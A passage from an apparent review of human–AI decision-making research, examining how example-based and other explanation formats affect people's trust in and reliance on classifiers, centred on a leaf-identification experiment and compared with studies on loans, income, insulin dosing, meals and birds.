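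Researchers who report "overreliance" may calculate different things. The person in the example followed wrong advice on 15 leaves. Yang and colleagues would report this as 15% of all leaves, but it is also 50% of the leaves that the classifier got wrong. Counting only switches from right to wrong gives five, or 25% of the cases where the person was initially right and the classifier was wrong. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides these five by all 50 initial disagreements, giving 10%. A reader who compares overreliance rates across experiments without checking the denominators could therefore see a fivefold difference even if people behaved identically.

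The 22 experiments also reported different measures, reflecting the lack of an agreed metric. The most common was the accuracy of people's final decisions, reported in 16. Thirteen reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance, so researchers have more often checked whether people follow bad advice than whether they ignore good advice.

Guo and colleagues argue that counting a person's errors may not show what went wrong. The person in the example gets 67 answers right, while the classifier alone gets 70. They would have done better by following every label, which suggests that they relied on the classifier too little. Yet the traditional count also shows 15 cases of overreliance.

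Guo and colleagues resolve this by comparing a person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the available information. In the example, an ideal decision-maker who always knew whose answer was better would get 90 leaves right, because both answers are wrong on the other 10. The real person switched 17 times, and would have got 77 right if every switch had been to correct advice. So of the 23 correct answers they missed, they lost 13 by switching too rarely and 10 by switching on the wrong leaves. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss, and measure both relative to how much the ideal decision-maker gains over the person or the system alone, whichever does better.

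Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did rely on it somewhat too much, but this accounted for very little of the loss. Most of it came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. The ideal is demanding, since people often cannot know who is right, but the distinction is useful for choosing a remedy. Telling people how accurate the system is might help if reliance loss is large, but if discrimination loss is large, they need something that helps them judge individual answers.

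### Whether behaviour is the real measure of trust

Some researchers treat behaviour as the real measure of trust and questionnaires as a poor substitute. They have a reasonable case, because a person can give a classifier a polite rating without risking anything, but if they follow a wrong prediction, they make a mistake and may lose money. Employers and hospitals also care more about the decisions people make than about how they feel.

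Lee and See warned that trust is only one of several reasons people follow advice. User B may have switched nine times because they trusted the classifier a great deal, or only because they knew they were bad at identifying leaves. A researcher who also asks about self-confidence may be able to tell which.

Whether people follow advice also depends on how much effort it takes to check. Casolin and colleagues describe a theory by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weigh that effort against the benefit of checking. If checking takes more time and thought than a mistake would be worth, a sensible person follows the advice without checking. In five studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce overreliance when they were easier to understand, and that people used them more when good performance paid better. Both effects can occur without any change in trust.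 Raees and Papangelis make a similar point about stakes, contrasting an email to one's boss, where a mistake could be embarrassing, with judging the sentiment of a tweet. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of two decision-support tools for industrial work, adds task difficulty as another influence.

People may also use an AI because they have no better option, like the students who turned to AI at two in the morning. Many experiments put people in a similar position. A participant who has to name a leaf, knows nothing about leaves and cannot look anything up will probably accept the classifier's answer, "Hazel", whatever they think of the classifier.

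People's attitudes can also differ while their behaviour stays the same. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Measuring only behaviour would have missed the difference in attitude.

Behaviour in an experiment may also differ from the behaviour that employers and hospitals care about. Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise, and that seven used a simulated system. Schemmer and colleagues paid participants a fixed fee plus 12 cents for each correct answer. People may check advice much more carefully when a patient's health is at risk, or less carefully at the end of a long shift.

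Behaviour is therefore only indirect evidence of trust. Randomly assigning people to see explanations or not removes some of the ambiguity, because existing differences in self-confidence or stakes should roughly balance out between the groups. But an explanation can also change causes of reliance other than trust. It may make checking easier, or raise people's confidence in their own judgement.

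This problem is especially clear with example-based explanations. A person who sees the new leaf beside several known hazel leaves may accept the label because they can see for themselves that it is hazel. They are less uncertain, so they need to trust the classifier less, even though their switch rate has gone up.

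## The leaf experiment: six ways to show examples

In the leaf experiment, people could often see for themselves whether a label was right, which helps explain why the results were so good and why they are hard to interpret as results about trust. Yang and colleagues ran the experiment with 33 staff members at the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They tested whether examples from the training data would help people decide when to follow a classifier, and whether it matters how the examples appear on the screen. The same people made decisions, rated the explanations and adjusted a trust meter, so the experiment also shows how far these measures can diverge.

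### How the algorithm chooses examples

The leaves come from a public dataset that covers 40 plant species, according to the dataset repository OpenML. Yang and colleagues kept the ten most common species, which left 125 leaves. Each leaf has an image and 14 measurements of its shape and texture. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, a standard type that draws boundaries between categories. It used only the measurements and was 71% accurate.

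An algorithm called "Escape Routes" chose the examples for each new leaf. In a talk about the experiment, Yang and colleagues compared it to finding the shortest routes from a city in Tennessee to another state. The algorithm finds the shortest routes from the new leaf to other species, and the leaves along the way become the explanation. Two members of the team later patented the method, and Arendt and Huang (2023), in the patent *Machine learning model explanation apparatus and methods*, set out the steps in more detail:

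1. **Describe the leaves in the classifier's terms.** The algorithm works out where the new leaf and every training leaf lie in relation to the classifier's boundaries. Two leaves count as similar if they match in the ways that matter for classification, even if they differ in other ways.
2. **Link neighbours.** It links two leaves if either is among the other's eight nearest neighbours. This produces a network called a nearest-neighbour graph, in which each link is as long as the distance between its two leaves.
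3. **Find the shortest paths.** It finds the shortest path from the new leaf to each training leaf. Together, these paths form a tree that branches out from the new leaf.
4. **Stop at the first leaf of another species.** If the classifier has labelled the new leaf "Hazel", a path can end at a primrose, but the algorithm deletes everything beyond that primrose.
5. **Remove dead ends.** It deletes any hazel leaf that does not lie on a path to another species.

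For example, suppose one path runs from the new leaf through hazels A and B to primrose C and then primrose D, and another runs through hazel E and ends at hazel F. Step 4 removes D, and step 5 removes E and F. The person sees A, B and C.

A and B show what hazel leaves look like, while C provides a contrast. B also lies between A and C, so the change from one species to the other should look less abrupt.

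The algorithm uses the true species of the training leaves but only the predicted species of the new one. If the new leaf is a primrose but the predicted species is hazel, the explanation still presents hazels as the leaf's own kind and primroses as the contrast. A person who notices that the new leaf looks more like the primroses has a good reason to reject the label.

### Three layouts and two kinds of picture

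Yang and colleagues arranged the chosen examples in a grid, a tree or a graph. The grid has one column for each species, with the new leaf at the top left and the most similar leaves highest in each column. The tree has the new leaf at the top, with lines following the paths down to other species. The graph adds more of the links between neighbours, and usually has the new leaf near the centre and other species around the edge. All three contain the same leaves, but the tree shows more than the grid about how they are related, and the graph shows the most.

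Each leaf appeared either as a greyscale image or as a rose chart, a circular chart with a petal for each of the 14 measurements. Leaves with similar measurements have similar roses. Yang and colleagues worried about overwhelming people, so they did not tell them what the petals stood for. People could compare the shapes of two roses but could not tell from them that a leaf was too elongated to be hazel.

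The experiment combined three layouts with two kinds of picture to make six explanations. In two control conditions, one with images and one with rose charts, people saw the new leaf and its label but no examples.

### What people did and what the researchers recorded

Participants imagined they were assistant botanists. Sixteen analysed data for their jobs or had a background in machine learning, and Yang and colleagues called them expert users. The remaining 17 worked in other fields or in administration. Each person completed all eight conditions over two sessions of about an hour and a half, held two to five days apart. One session used only images and the other only rose charts.

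Each condition had four practice leaves and 27 main ones. The researchers introduced each condition as a different "classifier", although the same program made every recommendation. They told people that all the classifiers were right about 70–90% of the time. After each decision, people learned whether the label was correct and whether their decision was good. Following every label would have produced 74% good decisions.

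The researchers recorded these responses:

| Measure | Scale and timing | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Following the recommendation | Yes or no, for every leaf | One label |
| Comfort with the decision | 1–7, for every leaf | The person's own decision |
| Helpfulness | 1–7, for every leaf with an explanation | The explanation |
| Trust meter | −100 to +100, adjustable at any time | The classifier |
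| Understanding and preference | At the end of a session | The layouts |
| Propensity to trust | 1–7, before the first session | The person's general tendency |

Yang and colleagues planned to ask participants how confident they were, but people in a pilot study did not know whether this meant confidence in the classifier or in their own decision. The researchers instead asked how comfortable participants felt about the decision.

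The trust meter was the only measure of people's trust in the classifier as a whole. However, the researchers analysed only the direction of each change, counting every rise as +1 and every fall as −1. Their results therefore do not show whether people trusted the classifiers with explanations more than those without.

Yang and colleagues define appropriate trust as a match between a system's perceived and actual performance, but they scored it as the percentage of good decisions and did not ask people how well they thought each classifier performed. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found that the field has no single definition of appropriate trust and that researchers confuse it with appropriate reliance.

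### Better decisions, especially with images

The researchers reported their results as Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in relation to how much the scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The brackets below contain 95% confidence intervals:

| Measure | Explanation compared with none | Images compared with rose charts |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | 0.84 (0.58 to 1.11) | 1.90 (1.60 to 2.20) |
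| Overtrust | −1.01 (−1.66 to −0.42) | −1.63 (−1.88 to −1.40) |
| Undertrust | −0.41 (−0.58 to −0.22), images only | −1.13 (−1.33 to −0.90) |
| Comfort with the decision | 0.84 (0.54 to 1.11) | 1.43 (1.23 to 1.64) |
| Helpfulness | Not applicable | 0.64 (0.40 to 0.84) |

Yang and colleagues give these figures as examples for each measure, mostly without specifying the layout. All six explanations improved people's decisions, and people who saw examples as images made good decisions almost every time. Explanations with rose charts reduced overtrust, but their effect on undertrust was inconclusive.

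With images, people accepted more of the correct labels and rejected more of the wrong ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart rather than just more suspicious.

Without explanations, people's decisions were about as accurate as the classifier. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) interprets this as a sign of overtrust. (Arendt worked on both papers.) It may well be, since people who follow every label match the classifier's accuracy exactly. But someone who rejects three correct labels and three wrong ones also matches it, without simply deferring to the classifier. The overtrust scores are better evidence because they count how often people followed wrong labels.

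Yang and colleagues also write that people with explanations did much better than either the classifier or a person alone. The laboratory repeats this claim in *Explainable Machine Learning with Ranked Prediction Covers and Escape Routes*, a web page that offers the method for licensing. But nobody in the experiment classified leaves without the classifier's help. Davis and colleagues explain that the researchers omitted this condition because they did not expect unaided people to have the necessary expertise. That assumption is reasonable for people working from memory, but the experiment did not test it.

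Feedback strongly affected the trust meter, with an effect of 0.73 (0.36 to 1.02) in one comparison and 0.95 (0.64 to 1.26) with rose charts. Explanations had a smaller effect of 0.49 (0.22 to 0.72) before people saw the feedback and 0.34 (−0.11 to 0.65) afterwards. When people had image-based explanations, they tended to lower the meter for a wrong label before being told it was wrong, but with rose charts they mostly waited for the feedback.

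### Propensity, expertise and familiarity with leaves

Yang and colleagues fitted a regression model for each of four outcomes to find out whether some kinds of people did better than others. They used 264 observations, one per person in each condition. The models included people's propensity to trust, expertise in machine learning and familiarity with leaves, whether they had an explanation, and whether they saw images or rose charts. They also included a separate baseline for each person, to allow for lasting differences that the other factors did not capture.

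Images and explanations had the strongest effects. The effects of propensity, leaf familiarity and expertise were inconclusive, except that non-experts felt more comfortable with their decisions. Non-experts may also have shown slightly more appropriate trust and slightly more overtrust.

The models accounted for these shares of the variation:

| Outcome | The five factors | The five factors and individual baselines |
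|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | 57% | 69% |
| Overtrust | 47% | 69% |
| Undertrust | 27% | 41% |
| Comfort with the decision | 57% | 65% |

For overtrust, individual baselines added 22 percentage points. Some people were therefore consistently more likely than others to follow wrong labels, and their propensity scores, expertise and familiarity with leaves did not explain why.

This is weak evidence that propensity has no effect. There were 264 observations but only 33 propensity scores, because each person's score was the same in all eight conditions. In a sample of 33, a simple correlation must reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, and researchers would often miss a real correlation of that size.

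The outcomes also make an effect of propensity hard to find. If trusting people follow more labels, both correct and incorrect, they will overtrust more and undertrust less, and the two changes will partly cancel out in their score for appropriate trust. The separate scores for overtrust and undertrust avoid this problem, but they measure decisions, and the comfort rating concerns the person's own choice. Yang and colleagues did not test whether propensity predicted the level of the trust meter, their closest measure to a questionnaire about the classifier. People also knew roughly how accurate the classifiers were and got feedback on every leaf, so propensity may have mattered less than in studies that did find an effect.

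### Where understanding, preference and decisions parted

People rated the grid as the easiest layout to understand, and most of them preferred it. With images, they made about equally good decisions with all three layouts, so this preference did them no harm. One comparison gave a difference of 0.09 (−0.28 to 0.45). Yet they rated trees as more helpful than graphs by 0.62 (0.22 to 0.96), and grids as perhaps slightly more helpful than trees.

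Few people liked the graphs. One participant complained of having to "jump all over the map" to compare leaves, and another said a graph "required too much interpretation" compared with the other layouts. A researcher who had only asked for opinions would probably have abandoned the graph, even though people made decisions about as well with it as with the grid.

With rose charts, most people still preferred the grid and found it the easiest to understand, but they made worse decisions with it. Their trust was more appropriate with trees and graphs, especially trees. Yet they felt about equally comfortable with their decisions in all three layouts, with a difference of −0.08 (−0.42 to 0.28) in one comparison.

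Yang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the links in a tree make up for the difficulty of reading rose charts. It is easy to see when two photographed leaves look alike, but harder to judge whether two roses with 14 unlabelled petals are similar enough to matter. The links provide some of this information by showing which leaves are neighbours and how the new leaf is connected to other species. A grid is easier to read partly because it omits these links, so people may have understood the grid very well without learning much about whether the label was right.

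The researchers recommend a grid when the pictures are easy to read, and a tree when they are difficult or untested. The advice for rose charts is based on people's decisions, but those decisions hardly differed for images, so the advice there is based mainly on what people liked. The layout comparisons are also less certain than the comparison between images and rose charts, because the differences were smaller.

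### Trusting the label or checking it

Image-based explanations may have worked so well because people were checking the labels themselves, as they would with a field guide. They could do this without any opinion of the classifier.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Its main example is a program that determines whether there is a way through a maze. If the program only answers "yes", people must either believe it or solve the maze themselves, but if it also draws the path, they can quickly check that the path does not cross a wall. Few explanations in published experiments allow this kind of check. Leaf images allow a rougher one, since a leaf's close resemblance to hazel is good evidence, but not proof, that it is hazel.

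Images also gave people information that the classifier did not have, since it used only 14 measurements and an image may show veins, an unusual outline or other details that those measurements miss. The rose charts contained only the measurements, so the large advantage of images does not show that they helped people understand the classifier better. They may only have helped people identify leaves. To test this, researchers could give another group typical photographs of all ten species, chosen without regard to the classifier's reasoning. If this group did equally well, the benefit would come from the reference pictures, and the Escape Routes algorithm would have added little.

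The experiment also cannot show how much the contrasting species mattered, because every explanation included them. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *PCNN* with photographs of birds. Sixty lay users decided whether to accept a classifier's label for each bird, with five example photographs to help them. For 33 people, all five photographs came from the predicted species, while the other 27 people saw one photograph of each of the five species that the classifier ranked most likely.

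| | Examples from the predicted species only | Examples from five species |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 91% | 80% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22% | 49% |
| Good decisions overall | 55% | 65% |

People who saw only the predicted species accepted nearly four in five wrong labels, presumably because different species can look very similar. Contrasting examples made people more sceptical of both correct and wrong labels, but also better at telling them apart (*d′* rose from about 0.6 to 0.8).

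Whether contrasting examples lead to better decisions overall depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues selected equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly labelled photographs, which rewards scepticism. If 20 of every 27 labels had been correct, as in the leaf experiment, and people had accepted and rejected labels at the same rates, the two groups would have made good decisions about 73% and 72% of the time. Contrasting examples alone therefore probably do not explain the near-perfect decisions in the leaf experiment. Ten species of leaf may have been easier to tell apart than 200 species of bird.

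### Feedback, the sample and the missing questionnaire

People also learned about leaves from the feedback, which confirmed the species name whenever a label was correct. There were only ten species to learn. Each person judged leaves 216 times in the main trials, but the dataset had only 125 leaves, so some must have been repeated. Yang and colleagues varied the order of the conditions, which should have stopped practice from favouring any one layout. But people using a plant-identification app don't usually find out straight away whether it was right, and without that training they might benefit less from the same examples.

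The sample of 33 is small, but this matters less for the main results than for the results on propensity. Everyone completed every condition, so the researchers could compare each person's results across conditions, and the intervals for the difference between images and rose charts are far from zero. It is less clear how well the results apply to other people. The participants worked at the laboratory that developed the method, received their normal salary for taking part and were supervised by at least one of the researchers. They may have studied the explanations more carefully than most users would.

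The leaf experiment did not give participants a trust questionnaire with several items about each classifier, which is its most important gap for understanding why questionnaires and behaviour disagree. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), an experiment on handwritten digits, shows what such a questionnaire can add. It tested 165 people, some of whom saw example-based explanations, and varied how many of the classifier's answers were wrong. Reported trust fell sharply when the error rate rose from 3% to 30%, but changed little between 30% and 60%. Explanations had no clear effect on reported trust, but people who saw them rated the classifier's mistakes as more correct.

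Davis and colleagues argue that researchers should test whether an explanation helps people do a task, and should measure trust only in long-term studies of complete systems in real use. They cite the leaf experiment as a good example of this approach because it compared people's decisions with and without explanations, and they would not regard its missing questionnaire as a fault. On their view, the experiment's main finding is secure, but it concerns how well people used the recommendations. People could use them well without changing their opinion of the classifier.

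## Examples compared with rules, features and other explanation formats

The leaf experiment tested six ways of showing examples but no other kind of explanation, so it cannot show whether rules or feature scores would have helped people as much. Experiments that compared several formats on the same task have had mixed results for examples. In some, examples helped people reject wrong advice. In another, they made people follow advice whether or not it was correct, and in a large recent one they made no measurable difference. Much of this variation seems to come from what the examples allowed people to check.

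### Four formats for one loan decision

Cau and Spano asked 288 people, most of whom knew little about lending, to accept or reject loan applications. One group worked alone. Another saw an AI system's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its accuracy in earlier tests. The other four groups also saw an explanation, which was example-based, feature-based, rule-based or counterfactual. Everyone made eight practice decisions with feedback and then eight without it. The AI was right about five of the eight.

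Cau and Spano expected feature-based explanations to produce the most accurate decisions, but no format clearly beat the others. Counterfactuals came closest to improving accuracy, although people found them harder to understand than feature-based explanations. Examples had no measurable effect on accuracy, reliance or how difficult people found the decisions.

This is puzzling at first because the examples and the counterfactuals looked almost the same on the screen. Both showed three other applicants and highlighted how they differed from the current one. But the examples came only with the AI's predictions for those applicants, not the correct decisions. If the AI would also have accepted three similar applicants, it is consistent, but it may be wrong about all four for the same reason. A counterfactual shows which changes would have reversed the prediction, so a person can judge whether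 those changes ought to matter.

Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct predictions, but their figures seem to fit better with the view that counterfactuals mainly helped people reject bad advice. This interpretation assumes that their statistical model uses wrong predictions as the baseline, as is common. In that case, counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a good decision when the AI was wrong and hardly changed them when it was right.

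The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect than any explanation. High confidence more than tripled the odds that people followed a prediction. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, because the researchers had chosen cases in which high-confidence predictions were right only half the time and low-confidence ones were right three-quarters of the time.

Cau and Spano also tested whether explanations help people more if they have a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. They compared the 143 people who scored lower on this trait with the 145 who scored higher. When given explanations, the high scorers were no more accurate than the low scorers and found the decisions no easier. An earlier experiment on nutrition had found that people with a high need for cognition generally performed better. Cau and Spano suggest that the loan task may have been too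 complex and unfamiliar for the trait to matter.

The experiment did not measure how much people said they trusted the AI, so it provides only half of the evidence needed to compare questionnaires with behaviour.

### Examples that expose the classifier's mistakes

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), examples worked much better when they included the correct answers. The 26 participants thought aloud as they made decisions. Half used details such as a person's age, occupation and working hours to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

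Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with a classifier's predictions. Eight came with feature-based explanations, which were bar charts for income and coloured words for biographies. The other eight came with examples, which were the two people in the training data most similar to the person in the case, each shown with the classifier's prediction and the truth. The classifier was right on 10 of the 16 cases.

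| Correct decisions | Person alone | Classifier alone | Person with features | Person with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 62.5% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

With examples, people did better than either they or the classifier did alone. They also did better with examples than with features when the classifier was wrong. Across the two tasks combined, they made the correct decision in 44% of those cases with examples and 21% with features, compared with 88% for both formats when the classifier was right.

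The examples helped by showing people how well the classifier had done on similar cases. Here are the example-based decisions in which its new prediction was wrong:

| Classifier's predictions for the two similar people | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|
| Both wrong | 20 of 23 |
| One wrong | 5 of 22 |
| Both right | 9 of 33 |

Mistakes by the AI on both similar cases were a reliable warning, because they never appeared beside a correct prediction. Without this warning, people shown examples were right in 14 of 55 cases (25%), little better than the 21% they managed with features. When the AI had been right about both similar cases, the examples may have reassured people about a wrong prediction.

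Chen and colleagues also found that feature-based explanations interfered with people's own judgement. One participant complained that the highlighted words made them "think less". Others rejected correct predictions because they disagreed with the exact weight of a feature, often over a trivial difference. Examples made it easier for people to judge the case before looking at the explanation, and a few learned something new from the comparison. One correctly rejected the prediction "teacher" after noticing that a biography resembled those of two professors, since all three people had shown work at "sophisticated" art venues.

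Their preferences barely reflected this benefit. Eleven people preferred features, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred features had made better decisions with examples. People who liked the features often found them quicker to use, and some liked having their attention guided.

As in the bird experiment, the gain in accuracy depends partly on how often the classifier was wrong. The researchers deliberately included many mistakes, but the classifiers were normally 81% accurate on income and 75% on professions. If the classifiers had made mistakes at their normal rate, and people had responded to correct and wrong predictions as they did in the experiment, people would have been right about 81% and 76% of the time, which is about the same as if they had followed every prediction.

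### Following advice without knowing when it is wrong

Examples did less to expose mistakes when van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested them with advice about insulin. The participants, who did not have diabetes, imagined that they did and decided whether to take a higher or lower dose than usual. Each of the two experiments had 45 people in three groups, which saw rules, examples or no explanation.

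A rule might state that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and that it would have advised a normal dose above 30. An example-based explanation might instead describe two past days, one at 7 degrees when the lower dose proved correct and one at 31 degrees when a normal dose did.

The first experiment tested how well people understood the system. People who saw rules were better at identifying which factor had decided the advice, and they felt they understood the system better. But they were no better at predicting what it would advise in new situations. Examples did not clearly improve any of these measures. Across the three groups, how well people thought they understood the system had almost no correlation (−0.01) with how well they predicted its advice.

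In the second experiment, the system was right two-thirds of the time. People practised on 18 cases with feedback and then made 30 decisions. Both rules and examples made them follow the system's advice more often, but neither clearly improved their decisions. The evidence for greater reliance was stronger for examples than for rules. The effect of rules was only just statistically significant after the researchers excluded one person who followed the advice a third of the time.

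The examples could not easily reveal the system's mistakes, because every past decision they described had proved correct. The system erred because some of its thresholds were slightly off. For example, it advised a higher dose above 31 degrees, when it should have done so above 26. To catch the mistake on a 28-degree day, a person had to work out the right threshold from the feedback. An example from a much hotter or cooler day would not have helped. Some participants said the examples encouraged trust. On average, people in the experiment thought the system was right 75% of the time, when the true figure was 67%.

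van der Waa and colleagues did not use a trust questionnaire, but they did ask people how well they could tell when the advice was correct. The answers did not differ significantly between formats. They also correlated at only 0.15 with the number of correct decisions, which could be due to chance.

### A format people trusted less but used better

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) measured trust through both questionnaires and behaviour. Its 102 participants saw photographs of 24 meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. Eighteen worked alone, 19 saw an AI's recommendations and 65 saw recommendations with explanations. The AI was simulated and gave the right answer for three meals in four.

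For half of the meals, the explanation was four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar. For the other half, it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Buçinca and colleagues describe the list as giving general rules, but it contained no "if–then" statements, so it was also rather like a feature-based explanation. People rated their trust by saying how far they agreed with a single statement.

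| | Examples | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Recommendations followed | 68% | 74% |

(The last row follows from the two above it, because each question had only two possible answers.)

In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people trusted the AI more when it explained its recommendations by listing ingredients than when it showed examples, and 63% preferred the ingredient lists. But they were much better at rejecting wrong recommendations when they saw examples. Buçinca's team concludes that researchers should not rely on ratings of trust or preference to predict how well people will perform.

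This conclusion is reasonable, but the questionnaire and behaviour did match in one respect. People followed more recommendations with the format they reported trusting more, even though their trust was less appropriate with that format. A researcher who had recorded only the agreement rate would have concluded that the questionnaire and behaviour matched. However, these results are averages for each format, so they do not show whether the individuals who reported more trust also followed more advice.

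The ratings also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people saw the same photographs and similar explanations, but learned how much fat each meal contained and predicted what the AI would decide. They trusted the AI slightly more with examples (3.55, versus 3.40 for ingredients), and 62% preferred the examples. Their predictions were equally accurate with both formats. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

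They attribute this to people avoiding mental effort when they can. To predict the AI's decision, people had to study the explanation, and they found the ingredient lists more demanding. When they only had to judge the meal, they could glance at a competent-looking list and accept the recommendation. In a third study, 11 people thought aloud while judging meals, and eight preferred the examples. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. It may have done the same for the people in the income and biography experiment, who might otherwise have overlooked some of the warnings.

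### Checking an answer or trusting a resemblance

People can use examples to check a label themselves, as they probably did in the leaf experiment. But the mere presence of similar leaves can also persuade them that the classifier is reliable, without helping them check the label.

If people use examples as evidence, they should become better at telling correct advice from wrong, but if examples only persuade, people should accept more of both. Examples can also persuade people without changing a recorded decision. In the handwriting experiment, they made a classifier's mistakes seem more correct. Cau and Spano describe an earlier stock-trading experiment in which people followed wrong but confident predictions more often when shown examples than when shown features or rules.

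Perceptual tasks give people a better chance to check an AI's answer against its examples. In the food experiment, the simulated AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, so its example photographs showed the wrong food, and anyone who compared them with the meal could notice. Few people can compare four loan applications this way when each has eleven attributes, and even those who notice every difference may not know which ones matter. However, the mistakes in the food experiment were unusually easy to see because the researchers had designed them. A real classifier can confuse two kinds of food, leaf or bird because they look alike, and then its examples will also look like the item being classified.

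Tables and text can still provide evidence if the examples include the correct answers. In the income task, people could see that the classifier had been wrong about two similar people without knowing much about salaries. Chen and colleagues expected such warnings to be especially useful to people who knew little about the task. The five people who had done worst alone improved from 44% to 53% correct with examples, but they would have got 62.5% right by following every prediction.

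Examples from **contrasting classes** can show people what the alternatives look like. In the bird experiment, people rejected far more wrong labels when the examples came from five species instead of one. But the insulin explanations also included a contrasting case and did not help people catch mistakes. According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin had earlier paired an example from the predicted class with one from another class and found no evidence that examples improved decisions more than features did. Wang and Yin used only examples that the model had classified correctly, so people could not see where it tended to go wrong. A contrast seems to help mainly when people can judge for themselves which example the new case resembles more.

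How typical the examples are also matters. When a classifier mistakes a leaf for hazel, an algorithm that picks the closest matches will usually still find an example that resembles the leaf. A typical hazel leaf may look quite different, which can alert the person to the mistake. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who saw typical members of each class accepted fewer wrong predictions than people who saw features. Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar the examples were to the new case, which made them do a comparison that other users might skip.

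The choice of cases also matters when people audit a model, because an auditor usually has time to look at explanations for only a few of its predictions. In *Caution to the Exemplars*, Leemann, Rong and colleagues (2023) tested whether it matters which predictions people see, using images and tables with 320 participants. The examples here are the cases the model is classifying, not training cases that explain its answer. Some were unambiguous, meaning that human raters agreed on the correct label, and others were ambiguous.

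Unambiguous cases increased trust when the explanations were plausible but reduced it when they were highly implausible, because people could more easily notice that something was wrong. A company that demonstrates its model only on unambiguous cases with plausible explanations could therefore win more trust than the same model would get on ambiguous ones. The effect also differed between images and tables.

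### What trust ratings reveal about formats

The experiment by Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared more formats than any other described here. A virtual robot advised 286 people, divided into eight groups, as they answered common-sense questions about imaginary people. One group saw no explanations, and the other seven each saw a different kind: similar past cases, feature scores, a counterfactual, a decision tree (a flow chart of true-or-false checks), a sentence naming the most important feature, the probability of each answer, or the percentage of experts who had chosen it.

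Afterwards, everyone filled in the Jian scale. People who had seen similar cases reported the most trust, averaging 66.2 out of 84, compared with 63.1 for people who saw no explanation and 60.5 for those who saw the experts' votes. None of these differences was statistically significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they followed correct or wrong advice, or in how many questions they got right.

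The format may still have made a difference. Each group had only about 36 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of several points. Silva and colleagues also wrote the explanations themselves, and each explanation supported the robot's advice even when the advice was wrong. Similar cases chosen to support a wrong answer are bound to be poor evidence. Finally, the instructions presented a different robot for every question, so it is unclear which robot people had in mind when they rated their trust at the end.

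People did rate the formats differently on a 30-item questionnaire about how usable and understandable the explanations were. Counterfactuals averaged 177 points, similar cases 172, no explanation 158 and probabilities 145. These ratings correlated with trust at 0.56. If Silva and colleagues had used a trust questionnaire with many items about understanding, they might well have found that trust differed between formats too.

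*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used Körber's questionnaire, which includes items about understanding and predictability. People worked with a system that suggests promising settings to try next, first without explanations and then with rules, pictures or written language. Total trust scores were higher with all three formats. With rules, for example, the average rose from 56.4 to 59.9, which is less than a fifth of a point per item. The items about understanding and predictability do not account for this rise, because their average stayed at 3.2.

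But the total also includes items on people's propensity to trust, and the average answer to those items rose from 2.7 to 2.9. Propensity is supposed to be stable, so either the explanations changed people's general attitude or, more likely, people answered those items with this system in mind. They also reported being more familiar with the system, which may only mean they had used it longer.

Other recent studies found that people like explanations in plain language. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants identifying fake reviews strongly preferred written explanations to highlighted words, and one called them "human-like and easy to digest". They also found the written explanations persuasive, which could be a disadvantage when the system is wrong. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found that novices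 responded better to narratives or examples, while experts valued technical detail and information about reliability. This study measured trust only by asking people, so it cannot show whether novices made better use of the formats they liked.

Studies of behaviour have found smaller differences within a single format. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* compared counterfactuals that give one alternative value with counterfactuals that give a range of values. People relied on the system significantly more than without an explanation only when they were given ranges and could see all the features of the case. The increase alone does not show that they judged the advice better.

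Explanations can help people judge a language model's answers to questions they could not solve themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked people whether they knew the answer to each question, might be able to work it out, or could not solve it. On questions they could not solve, people judged the model's answers much more accurately when they saw its reasoning, or a summary of it, than when they saw only the solution.

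## What explanations do to reported trust and to behaviour

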